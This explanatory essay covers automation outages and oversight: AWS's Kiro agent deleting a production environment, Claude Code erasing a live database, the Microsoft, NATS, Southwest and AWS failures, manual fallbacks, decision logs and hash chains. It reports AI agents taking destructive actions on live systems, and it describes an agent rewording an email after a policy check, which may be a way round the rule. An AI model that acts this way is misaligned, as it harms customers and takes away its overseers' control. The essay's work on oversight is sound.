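At Knight, people made the changes that caused the fault and the one that worsened it, but some companies now let AI agents change running systems. In February 2026, Reuters summarised a Financial Times report that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, carry out changes in December 2025. The tool reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup that the software ran in, and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior employee told the Financial Times, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

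Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

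The two accounts are mostly consistent. If the press account is right, the tool could delete the environment because the engineer's permissions allowed it, and a person with those permissions could have done the same. But a person might have hesitated to delete a live environment to fix a small problem, so permissions that cause no trouble for a cautious engineer may be too broad for an agent.

Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't said who counts as a peer or whether the review covers access by agents.

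Amazon's shopping site had outages in March 2026. One on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. An internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have.

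It is also unclear whether Amazon added approvals after these outages. An earlier Fortune article (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in an email that AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior ones. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The only added approval it has confirmed is the peer review after the December incident.

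### Approving a change without seeing its consequences

An approval step can only stop the harmful changes that the approver recognises. Suppose engineers and agents propose 1,000 changes a week, and ten of them would cause an outage. Approvers who recognise 80 per cent of those ten let two through, while those who recognise 20 per cent let eight through. At five minutes per change, the approvals take about 83 hours a week in both cases. A second approver who looks at the same screen will probably miss many of the same changes.

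Approvers usually see a command or some code, and the same command can be harmless in a test environment and disastrous in a live one. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course material, when it should only have removed duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and blamed himself for removing safety checks by letting the agent both make and execute the changes. But if the agent had asked him first, he might well have approved the deletion, because he could have believed it would remove only duplicates.

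David Loker of the code review company CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about his company's system. He said it might have passed a quick review and would have brought down the database. The engineer in Amazon's March incident acted on advice from an outdated wiki, and a senior colleague who trusted the same wiki could have approved the same change. Approvers also may not look closely. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", which matches what Mitchell and colleagues expect of tired users.

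An approval step still gives someone time to ask a question, and it attaches a name to the change, although proving later that this person approved that exact action requires logs. To catch more mistakes, approvers need a preview of what the change will create, alter and delete, in which environment, and how they could reverse it. A line stating that the change would delete the live database might have been enough for Grigorev to catch the mistake.

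A preview is less useful when a change causes damage outside the system being changed. Before Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, a preview of the new database permissions could have been accurate without showing that another program's query would start returning duplicates. It therefore seems sensible to also limit the damage in ways that help even when the approver misses the problem. A company can withhold permission to delete live systems, apply a change to one region at a time, or keep deleted data for a week before erasing it.

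### Microsoft 365 and the limits of rollback

Rollback tools work best on recent changes, but on 12 November 2026 Microsoft had to undo one from July. Its mail service, Exchange Online, stopped working for most affected users, with active disruption from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 the next, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026).

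Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, explained the failure in a public statement, which IANS's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces. The July change contained a hidden defect that could make gateway servers, which pass traffic to Microsoft 365 services, stop responding under certain loads. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then about 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service for another reason, and traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, moved to it from a separate gateway.

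Some servers froze under extra load. Microsoft's traffic software automatically redirected users from the frozen servers to healthy ones, a routine intervention that normally protects the service. This time it made the healthy servers more likely to freeze too, and in less than two hours more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

Microsoft's first diagnosis was also wrong. It blamed high load in several regions and corrected itself hours later, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*. The main problem was that too many servers were unavailable, although Lamanna later said the moved Teams traffic also contributed.

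Lamanna said the normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse the defect because it was several months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

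Servers that returned too soon froze again under the waiting traffic. Suppose a service needs 60 of its 100 servers to carry its normal traffic. If only 20 are running, each faces three times the load it can handle. If ten more return, each still faces twice the load it can handle, so all 30 may fail. The service stabilizes only when at least 60 return together, or more if there is a backlog, unless operators first restrict the traffic. Microsoft restricted some kinds of traffic and repaired large groups of servers together, sometimes more than half of a region.

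A rollback tool can also fail because of the fault it is supposed to correct. In September 2020, a faulty update to Microsoft's sign-in service skipped the usual testing stages and went straight to customers' systems. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that staff knew within five minutes that something was wrong, but the automated rollback failed because its deployment records were corrupt. Staff had to change the settings by hand, and finished about two and a half hours after the trouble began. Microsoft later expanded its rollback drills. A drill run without those records would also test the manual fallback.

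### Finding out which actions completed

Stopping or repairing a pipeline doesn't settle the cases that were in progress. On 16 November 2026, four days after the Microsoft outage began, JPMorgan Chase delayed some customers' transactions for hours. The bank's spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said the problem was not cyber-related, according to the Associated Press' *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026). According to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*, Chase said nothing other than a bug was involved, so it didn't attribute the problem to AI.

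Other banks' systems kept working, but their customers could face delays when sending money to Chase customers or receiving it from them. IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* reports that by about 6.30 pm Eastern Time, Chase said transactions were posting normally. An FBI official cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* traced the fault to a software release earlier that day. If that is right, restoring the previous release might have fixed the bug, but it wouldn't have shown the sender of a delayed payment whether the money had been sent.

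A sender who gets no confirmation can't tell whether the payment was lost, is still waiting in a queue, or went through. Suppose 10,000 payments have no confirmation, of which 6,000 completed, 1,500 are waiting and 2,500 were lost. If the sender's software retries them all, 7,500 people are paid twice, but if it retries none, 2,500 are never paid.

Reconciliation means comparing the sender's records with the recipient's, case by case, to find out which actions were completed. Operators should first turn off automatic retries and let the queue empty, or the records may change during the comparison. They can then match the two lists by a shared identifier and resend only the payments missing from the recipient's list. Matching by date and amount is riskier, because two identical bus fares on the same day may both be genuine.

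Operators sometimes have to resend data. In November 2023, some American bank transfers arrived with parts of their data obscured, and banks couldn't process them. Chase told Fox Business (*Customers at major US banks hit with deposit delays*) that the companies making the deposits were working to resend the payment files. Resending a whole file without checking for duplicates would have repeated any transfers in it that had already gone through.

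Customers can lose money and time to duplicate payments even if the bank later reverses them. In June 2023, Chase customers reported that rent and bill payments had left their accounts twice, and some waited on the phone for nearly an hour or more, according to the Associated Press article *Chase online banking bug causing double transactions, fees*. Chase said it was reversing the duplicates and adjusting related fees. The cause was a bug, and there was no sign that retries were involved, but a retry that duplicated payments would cause customers the same trouble.

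Engineers can prevent many duplicates with an idempotency key, a unique number that the sender attaches to a request and repeats with every retry. The recipient's software stores the number with the result. If the same number arrives again, the software returns the stored result instead of paying a second time. This fails if the recipient deletes its stored numbers too early, if a company in between doesn't pass the number on, or if the software crashes after paying but before storing the number. It also won't stop a worried customer from entering the payment again in the app, because the app will give the new request a new number.

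Knight's losses came from a similar gap. Another part of its order system had recorded that the 212 customer orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS, which kept sending more orders. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Continuous reconciliation of this kind could have exposed the fault within seconds.

Retries can be useful when the receiving system recognises duplicates or when a duplicate does little harm. During the Microsoft outage, mail servers elsewhere kept trying to deliver messages, which added to the backlog but kept the messages from being lost. Microsoft extended the period for these attempts from 24 to 48 hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that no email was lost. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft conferma* describes Microsoft's final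 report more precisely, stating that all queued business mail arrived but delayed messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired. Microsoft didn't say how many messages expired.

A purchase approval that arrives a day late counts as delivered, but the offer may have lapsed. PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026) advises companies to check important transactions against the notifications they should have produced, and warns that restarting automated processes without checking could create duplicate requests. The outage could also delay searches of Microsoft's audit logs, so some companies may have had to wait before they could check.

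## Running the operation by hand when automation stops

While engineers repair a stopped pipeline, parcels, passengers and orders keep arriving, and people have to handle them by hand or turn them away. In logistics and transport, the people who take over usually start from a plan that software made and have to change it without the software's help.

### Why one change to a plan disturbs others

Delivery software often plans drivers, vehicles and stock together because each choice limits the others. Suppose three drivers have to cover three rounds, and each driver would need the following number of minutes for each round.

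| Driver | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Ben | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Cara | 70 | 75 | 70 |

The software pairs each driver with one round, and each round with one driver, so that the total time is as short as possible. It sends Ana east, Ben north and Cara south, which takes 170 minutes in total. A dispatcher might notice that Ana would finish the northern round ten minutes sooner than the eastern one and swap her with Ben. But Ben would then need 40 minutes more, raising the total to 200 minutes.

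With three drivers and three rounds there are six possible plans, so the dispatcher could check them all. With 20 drivers and 20 rounds there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Real plans also have to account for working hours, refrigerated loads and the order in which warehouse staff packed each van. If the parcels for the first stop are nearest the doors, a driver who reverses the round will have to dig past them.

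If the screen shows only the chosen plan, the dispatcher can't see why Ana is going east, because the reason depends on how long Ben would take if they swapped. Yesterday's plan may not help either, since one extra parcel can lead the software to choose a very different plan with almost the same total. While the software is running, the dispatcher can force the swap, let the software replan everything else and compare the totals, but during an outage the dispatcher has to make the swap to find out what it disrupts.

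Planning each resource separately makes each plan simpler, but the plans can contradict one another. Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union at Southwest Airlines, gave the US Senate an example in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. After a disruption, a program nicknamed the Baker rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. Another program, SkySolver, then scheduled the pilots and flight attendants, and its solutions could conflict with the Baker's.

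### How long a backlog lasts

Suppose a warehouse receives 10,000 orders an hour. Its planning software fails for four hours, and people can process only 1,000 orders an hour by hand.

backlog = (orders arriving per hour − orders handled by hand per hour) × hours of outage

That leaves 9,000 × 4, or 36,000, orders waiting. When the software returns, the warehouse has 10 per cent spare capacity, so it can process 11,000 orders an hour. But 10,000 new orders still arrive each hour, which leaves capacity for only 1,000 of the waiting ones.

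hours to clear = backlog / (capacity per hour − orders arriving per hour)

Clearing the backlog therefore takes 36 hours, or nine hours for every hour of the outage. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Orders waiting when the software returns | Hours to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 36 |
| People handle 2,000 orders an hour | 32,000 | 32 |
| The outage lasts three hours | 27,000 | 27 |
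| Spare capacity is 20 per cent | 36,000 | 18 |
| The warehouse refuses a tenth of new orders until it has caught up | 36,000 | 18 |

Doubling the manual rate saves four hours, much less than the other changes do. Refusing orders is quick to arrange, but the warehouse would turn away 18,000 customers over those 18 hours.

How long customers wait during a backlog that takes 36 hours to clear depends on which orders staff process first. If they work strictly in sequence, the longest wait is about 3.6 hours, but everyone who orders during the next day and a half is affected. If they process new orders first, most customers notice nothing, but some of the original 36,000 orders wait a day and a half. Even a short wait can delay delivery by a whole day if the order misses the evening lorry.

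The arithmetic also assumes that orders arrive at a steady rate and are still worth processing when someone gets to them. Both assumptions failed in the cases below.

### The air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023

Before a flight enters UK airspace, a program at NATS, the country's main air traffic control company, reads its flight plan and extracts the part that controllers need. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the whole system.

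The program found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates that a European system had added later, because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it. The program disconnected itself to avoid sending controllers corrupt data. Its backup, which ran the same software, then received the same plan and disconnected too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

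Staff had seven terminals for typing in flight plans and could process about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at the peak. Controllers still had stored data for the next four hours of flights, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff therefore used the terminals mainly to update flights already in the air. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 30 by 13:00. Nobody reported a safety incident caused by the failure, but it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

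Finding the cause took about four and a half hours. It was a public holiday, so the engineer who knew the system was on call at home. After trying to fix it remotely, the engineer travelled to the site for a full restart and arrived more than three hours after the failure. The faulty plan was still at the front of a queue, so each time staff reconnected the program, it received the plan again and disconnected. NATS contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, only after four hours. Its engineers recognised that staff had to move the plan to a different queue, and estimated that they had found this solution within half an hour. An earlier call would probably have shortened the outage, though perhaps not by the full length of the delay, because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time they called.

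NATS estimated that handling 80 per cent of the automatic volume by hand would take about 200 extra staff, working around the clock for the busiest seven months, and cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected them to make more errors. The reviewers put the total cost of the outage at £75 million to £100 million. On those figures, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they completely prevented an outage of this size every seven to nine years. The reviewers accepted that full manual cover wasn't justified, but they wanted skilled engineers on site when traffic was heavy.

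In June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 software had a much less disruptive fallback, a check that would have sent this one plan to staff and carried on with the rest. The supplier left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS couldn't have noticed because it hadn't known the check existed.

### Southwest's crew-scheduling collapse

In December 2022, Southwest's software kept running, but its crew records became too outdated to use. The airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023).

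Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, explained the sequence in testimony to the same Senate hearing. A winter storm shut down most of the airline's flying at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its flight crews were based. Crews generally worked three-day assignments across the network, so a crew stuck in Denver also missed its later flights elsewhere. As the storm moved east, the airline cancelled more flights shortly before departure, and each cancellation changed more crews' assignments. Schedulers couldn't update the records fast enough, and the software couldn't reassign crews without current records.

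Schedulers ended up matching crews to flights with pencil and paper. Murray said crews spent hours on hold trying to reach them. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers instead of flying, and almost all the cancelled flights had a captain and first officer assigned when they were cancelled. The union had an interest in showing there were enough pilots, but its account fits Watterson's description of crews that the software could no longer place.

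Southwest recovered by cutting its schedule by two-thirds for three days, then returned to a full schedule on 30 December. To see why this can work, suppose a disrupted airline's crews need 500 schedule changes an hour but its schedulers can record only 200. The backlog grows by 300 an hour, and each outdated record may lead to a wrong assignment that needs another change. Flying only a third of the schedule might reduce the changes needed to about 170 an hour, so the schedulers can start to catch up.

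The two witnesses disagreed about the cause. Murray blamed years of underinvestment and pointed out that other airlines had used the same crew software through the storm without trouble. In the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's hearing excerpts (2023), Watterson called weak winter preparation the root cause and promised a fix to the crew software for the next day. Both explanations could be right, since the storm caused the first cancellations and slow scheduling then spread them.

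Southwest later spent more than $112.4 million on its control centre, including software that helps aircraft and crews recover from disruption. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation credited this spending with raising the airline to third among the ten largest US carriers for both punctuality and completed flights. In 2022 it had ranked sixth on punctuality and eighth on completed flights. The rankings are encouraging, but they don't show how well the new software would work if two large bases closed at once.

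Neither the NATS nor the Southwest failure involved machine learning. NATS's program followed fixed rules, and Southwest's crew planner needed records that people hadn't managed to update. A learned model would depend on current records just as much. NATS's program stopped and raised an alarm, but a learned model might fail silently. It might, for example, use old vehicle locations to predict journey times that are plausible but wrong.

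### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, an AWS outage began in which two automated processes conflicted and people had to repair the result. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault was in the software that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

One component regularly writes new address plans, and three independent copies of another component put them into effect. One copy was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a much newer one, which the late copy overwrote. The other copy was meanwhile deleting old plans and deleted the one the late copy had just installed. This left DynamoDB's address blank, and none of the copies could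 repair it.

Engineers located the problem in 50 minutes and restored the address by 2:25 am. Part of EC2, the service that rents out computing power, then stopped working properly. EC2's management software must hold a lease on each physical server, renewed every few minutes, before it can start new work there. Many leases had lapsed during the outage. When the software tried to renew them all, the attempts timed out and it queued them again. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, so engineers cautiously tried several measures. At 4:14 am they restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 am.

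Spare capacity alone may not clear a backlog if expired requests rejoin the queue. Suppose 60,000 requests are waiting, the software processes 1,000 a minute, and a request expires after ten minutes. Only the first 10,000 can succeed. The other 50,000 expire and rejoin the queue, and if the software also spends time on expired requests, it may stop making progress. Admitting fewer than 10,000 requests at a time lets the software finish each batch before the requests expire.

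Because of the delays, new machines started before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy equipment back. EC2 returned to normal at 1:50 pm, more than 11 hours after the original fault was fixed.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* notes that Amazon's summary didn't address why the recovery took so long, and mentions a claim by *The Register*, a technology news site, that experienced staff had left and taken their knowledge with them. The missing procedure is a better-supported explanation for part of the delay. AWS says it is building tests of the lease software's recovery, and it disabled the address automation worldwide pending a fix.

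### Evidence that people lose the skill

A fallback also depends on whether people can still do the work. Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade without practice, but few studies have measured this among people who use AI. A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues.

That study covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies. It included only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later examinations.

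Detection fell by six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they didn't assign doctors or patients at random. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have polyps, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Seasonal changes or an existing downward trend could also explain part of the result.

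*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial published in 2026, still described the evidence on long-term learning and skill loss as scarce. The trial tracked how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that Norway's national quality registry already uses. Logistics firms could similarly record how many orders or routes each team completes correctly in manual drills, so that they would notice a decline in skill before an outage.

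The Polish result concerns a visual task that doctors still performed regularly without help. A dispatcher who hasn't planned a round by hand for two years may have lost more skill, but might also recover it within an hour. The study can't show whether either is true.

An organization can also lose knowledge when its staff leave. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's reviewers expected the expertise needed to maintain NATS's existing flight-data systems to be effectively unavailable by 2030, because the staff who have it will have retired. NATS had earlier aimed to replace the systems in 2015 and now plans to do so in 2030. Another delay could leave it running software that nobody there fully understands.

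### What a manual fallback needs

People who take over need current data that they can open without the failed system. A delivery firm's staff need to know at least where each vehicle is, what it carries, how long its driver may still work and which deliveries are urgent. The firm could copy this data to a separate system every ten minutes. At 10,000 orders an hour, the latest copy could lack up to about 1,700 orders, which staff would have to recover from customers' confirmations or another source. Staff also need a way to record changes during the outage, or the copy will become as outdated as Southwest's crew records.

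Access to the copy has to be independent too. At NATS, the design of the system made it hard to verify the on-call engineer's password. At AWS, engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could proceed with the recovery. Printed contact details for suppliers would still work during such failures.

The manual plan should be simpler than the automatic one. A dispatcher could give each driver a fixed group of streets instead of recalculating every round. Vans would travel further and some would leave half empty, but if a van broke down, the dispatcher could see which streets had lost their driver without working through the other rounds.

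Staff then have to practise it. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend simulation training and exercises because stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis, though they don't measure how much training helps. A firm can have dispatchers plan a real day's orders by hand while the software runs the operation. This doesn't delay parcels, and it gives the firm a measured manual rate for the backlog calculation. The firm should also run some drills with the usual screens and logins switched off.

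Drills need to include other companies. NATS held its first conference call with airlines and airports more than three hours after the failure, and some airports learned of it from the news. The phone system couldn't handle the number of callers, which the reviewers thought realistic testing should have revealed. Airlines said that an earlier warning would have let them prepare, while NATS worried that false alarms would cause disruption of their own. Airlines also change more flight plans during a disruption as they look for ways around it, which gives staff more to type when their capacity is already reduced.

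Someone also has to decide in advance which work comes first. In the warehouse example, people can handle a tenth of the orders by hand. If urgent orders, such as medicines, make up less than that and staff can identify them, none has to wait for the software to return. Without such a rule, staff may first serve the customers who phone most often. AWS made this kind of choice when it slowed background jobs to protect requests that needed an immediate answer, and NATS exempted some priority flights from its limits.

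The firm should name one person who can apply the order of priority and reduce new work. NATS made decisions jointly, and nobody was accountable for managing the incident as a whole. A duty manager at the warehouse might have authority to stop accepting non-urgent orders once the outage has lasted 30 minutes, when about 4,500 orders would be waiting. If the manager then accepted only 1,000 an hour, the backlog would stay at 4,500 instead of reaching 36,000, and the warehouse could clear it in four and a half hours after the outage.

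Before the software takes over again, staff have to enter the work they did by hand and reconcile it with the software's records. Otherwise the software may send a second van to a customer who already has the parcel, or give a full new round to a driver who has already worked nine hours. It is safer to switch one depot or region back to the software at a time, and to keep the manual team in place until the software's plans match where the vans are.

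## Keeping logs that can settle a question

People often dispute an automated decision long after engineers have fixed whatever went wrong. A customer asks in September why a bank held a payment in March, or a regulator asks who released it. By then the bank has probably changed the model, the threshold and some of the customer's details, so staff can answer only from what the pipeline logged at the time.

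### What a decision record holds

A decision record is the log entry that lets someone later check a single decision. In the sample below, a fraud model held a payment of €18,400 and an employee released it.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | PAY-48213, the same at every step of the pipeline |
| Inputs as the model saw them | Amount €18,400; recipient's country blank; recipient's account 41 days old |
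| Model and rule versions | Fraud model 7.2; rule set 118 |
| Threshold | Hold at a score of 75 or more |
| Output | 81 |
| Action taken | Held, then released |
| Approver | Employee account r.novak, for €18,400 to the account ending 0417 |
| Time (UTC) | Scored 10:02:11; approved 10:19:05; released 10:19:07 |

The recipient's country was blank when the model scored the payment. If a clerk fills it in the next day, anyone who looks up the payment in September will see "Portugal" and may not understand why the score was high. The approver's entry includes the amount and the recipient because an approval of "PAY-48213" alone wouldn't show whether someone changed the recipient afterwards.

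*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. A bank whose log has no approver field can't show that staff approved every payment above €10,000, even if they did.

Failed attempts belong in the log too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. Investigators couldn't tell from the final email alone whether the agent had got round the rule. The shared case identifier links these entries into a trace. Investigators need that trace to find the step where a failure became unavoidable.

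Even a full record of this kind leaves out much of what the approver did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss breakdowns in how people delegate work and oversee it. A bank could also record which screen the employee saw and how long it was open, but that wouldn't prove the employee read it.

### What the records cost

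Suppose each record holds 500 inputs of about ten bytes each, or five kilobytes. A company with 10 million payments a day and five decision steps per payment would store 250 gigabytes a day, or about 91 terabytes a year, which a large payment company can afford. Storing inputs is harder for a video platform. At 20 megabytes per video, the roughly 380 million daily uploads estimated earlier for TikTok would take up 7,600 terabytes a day. The platform could store a digital fingerprint of each video instead, but if the author deletes the video, the fingerprint can only confirm that someone else's copy matches the original.

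Logging also takes time. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action in advance and writes a tamper-evident record. That delay hardly matters in a card authorisation that takes a second, but it would make a one-millisecond scoring step take about nine times as long.

Some firms keep full records for only a sample of cases. One case in 100 may be enough to estimate an error rate, but a bank that sampled at that rate would have no full record of about 99 per cent of disputed payments. Sampling also breaks up traces if each step chooses its own cases. If five steps each keep one case in ten independently, only one case in 100,000 has a complete trace. All five steps keep the same cases if they apply the same rule to the case identifier, such as keeping those that end in 7.

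A reasonable compromise is to store a short record of every decision, and the full inputs only for a random sample and for every hold, override and error. Silent failures would appear mainly in the random sample, since nothing about them looks unusual.

How long a firm should keep its logs depends on how long a fault can stay hidden. Starling's sanctions screening had the wrong setting for more than five years. A bank that deleted its logs after six months couldn't use them to show when such a fault began. But a log of inputs is a second copy of customers' personal data, and the longer a firm keeps it, the more data a thief or a curious employee can find in it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of draft logging standards, describes storing logs long-term only when the firm needs them for legal or regulatory purposes, and including user identifiers only where privacy permits.

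### How a hash chain works

People can also dispute whether someone changed the log afterwards. Many systems guard against such changes with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and if the function is good, nobody can feasibly find different data with that fingerprint.

A hash chain calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

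hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

In a toy version, each entry is a payment in euros. Multiplying the previous fingerprint by seven, adding the payment and keeping the last two digits gives the entry's fingerprint. With a starting fingerprint of zero, payments of 120, 75 and 342 give fingerprints of 20, 15 and 47.

| What happened to the log | Entries | Stored fingerprints | Does the chain verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
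| Nothing | 120, 75, 342 | 20, 15, 47 | Yes |
| Someone later changed 75 to 65 | 120, 65, 342 | 20, 15, 47 | No, the second should be 5 |
| The software never recorded the 75 | 120, 342 | 20, 82 | Yes |
| The software wrote 65 in the first place | 120, 65, 342 | 20, 5, 77 | Yes |

Someone who changed the 75 to 65 could also recalculate the later fingerprints, giving 20, 5 and 77, and the chain would verify again. The firm therefore needs to send its latest fingerprint regularly to an outsider, such as its auditor. If the auditor received 47 at midnight and finds 77 in its place in the morning, it knows that someone rewrote the log. Real fingerprint functions work the same way but have far more possible fingerprints than the toy version's 100.

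The chain exposes later changes to log entries, but it can't show that an entry was false from the start or that an event is missing, because an event that never entered the log leaves no gap in the chain. Digital signatures, the strongest of the four levels of protection that Nian and colleagues list, have the same limits. They show who signed an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have left something out.

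Hash chains also make it harder to delete personal data, since removing an entry breaks the chain. A firm can avoid this by storing the data separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain. It should add a random value to the data before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise someone could recover a card number, for example, by trying every possible number until one matched. If the firm later deletes both the data and the random value, the chain can still be verified, but nobody can recover what the entry contained.

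### The Post Office's own records as proof

The British Post Office case shows how much harm an organisation can do by treating its own records as proof. Its Horizon system, which Fujitsu supplied, calculated how much money each branch should have. When a branch appeared to have less, the Post Office held its self-employed manager, the sub-postmaster, responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, but sub-postmasters had no access to Fujitsu's records of known faults.

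In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Sir Wyn Williams, the chair of the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that its data was always accurate. Williams also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

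A hash chain would not have prevented this, because it would have verified a miscalculated balance as readily as a correct one. The branch also had its own cash count, which did not match the balance in Horizon. A mismatch means that at least one record is wrong or that money is missing, but it doesn't show which. The Post Office assumed that Horizon was right. For some transactions, a third record, such as a bank's own entry for the same deposit, might have shown that Horizon was wrong.

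### Naming the evidence before checking a claim

Organisations can prevent some arguments over records by agreeing in advance what would count as proof. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that anyone who makes a claim about an agent should first name the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" can't be checked because it includes none of these details.

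An auditor then returns one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao works through the claim that "a person approves every external email", made by a firm whose agent summarises legal documents and emails them. The checkable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each must fall within a grant, which is a permission from an authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. This version is narrower than the original claim because it leaves out emails without attachments and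 lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep their own log. The table shows how the verdict changes with the evidence.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent sent |
| For one email, all three logs agree, and the approval came first | This email complied | The other emails still need checking |
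| The agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant | Claim contradicted | One violation is enough |
| The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable | The lost log may have contained a grant |
| The agent's signed log verifies with three emails, but the gateway shows four | Fourth email undecidable | A person may have sent it from the same account |

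The chat confirmation doesn't count as approval because the agent's own interface wrote it, and the policy requires a grant from the server. Even a valid grant couldn't show what the approver understood.

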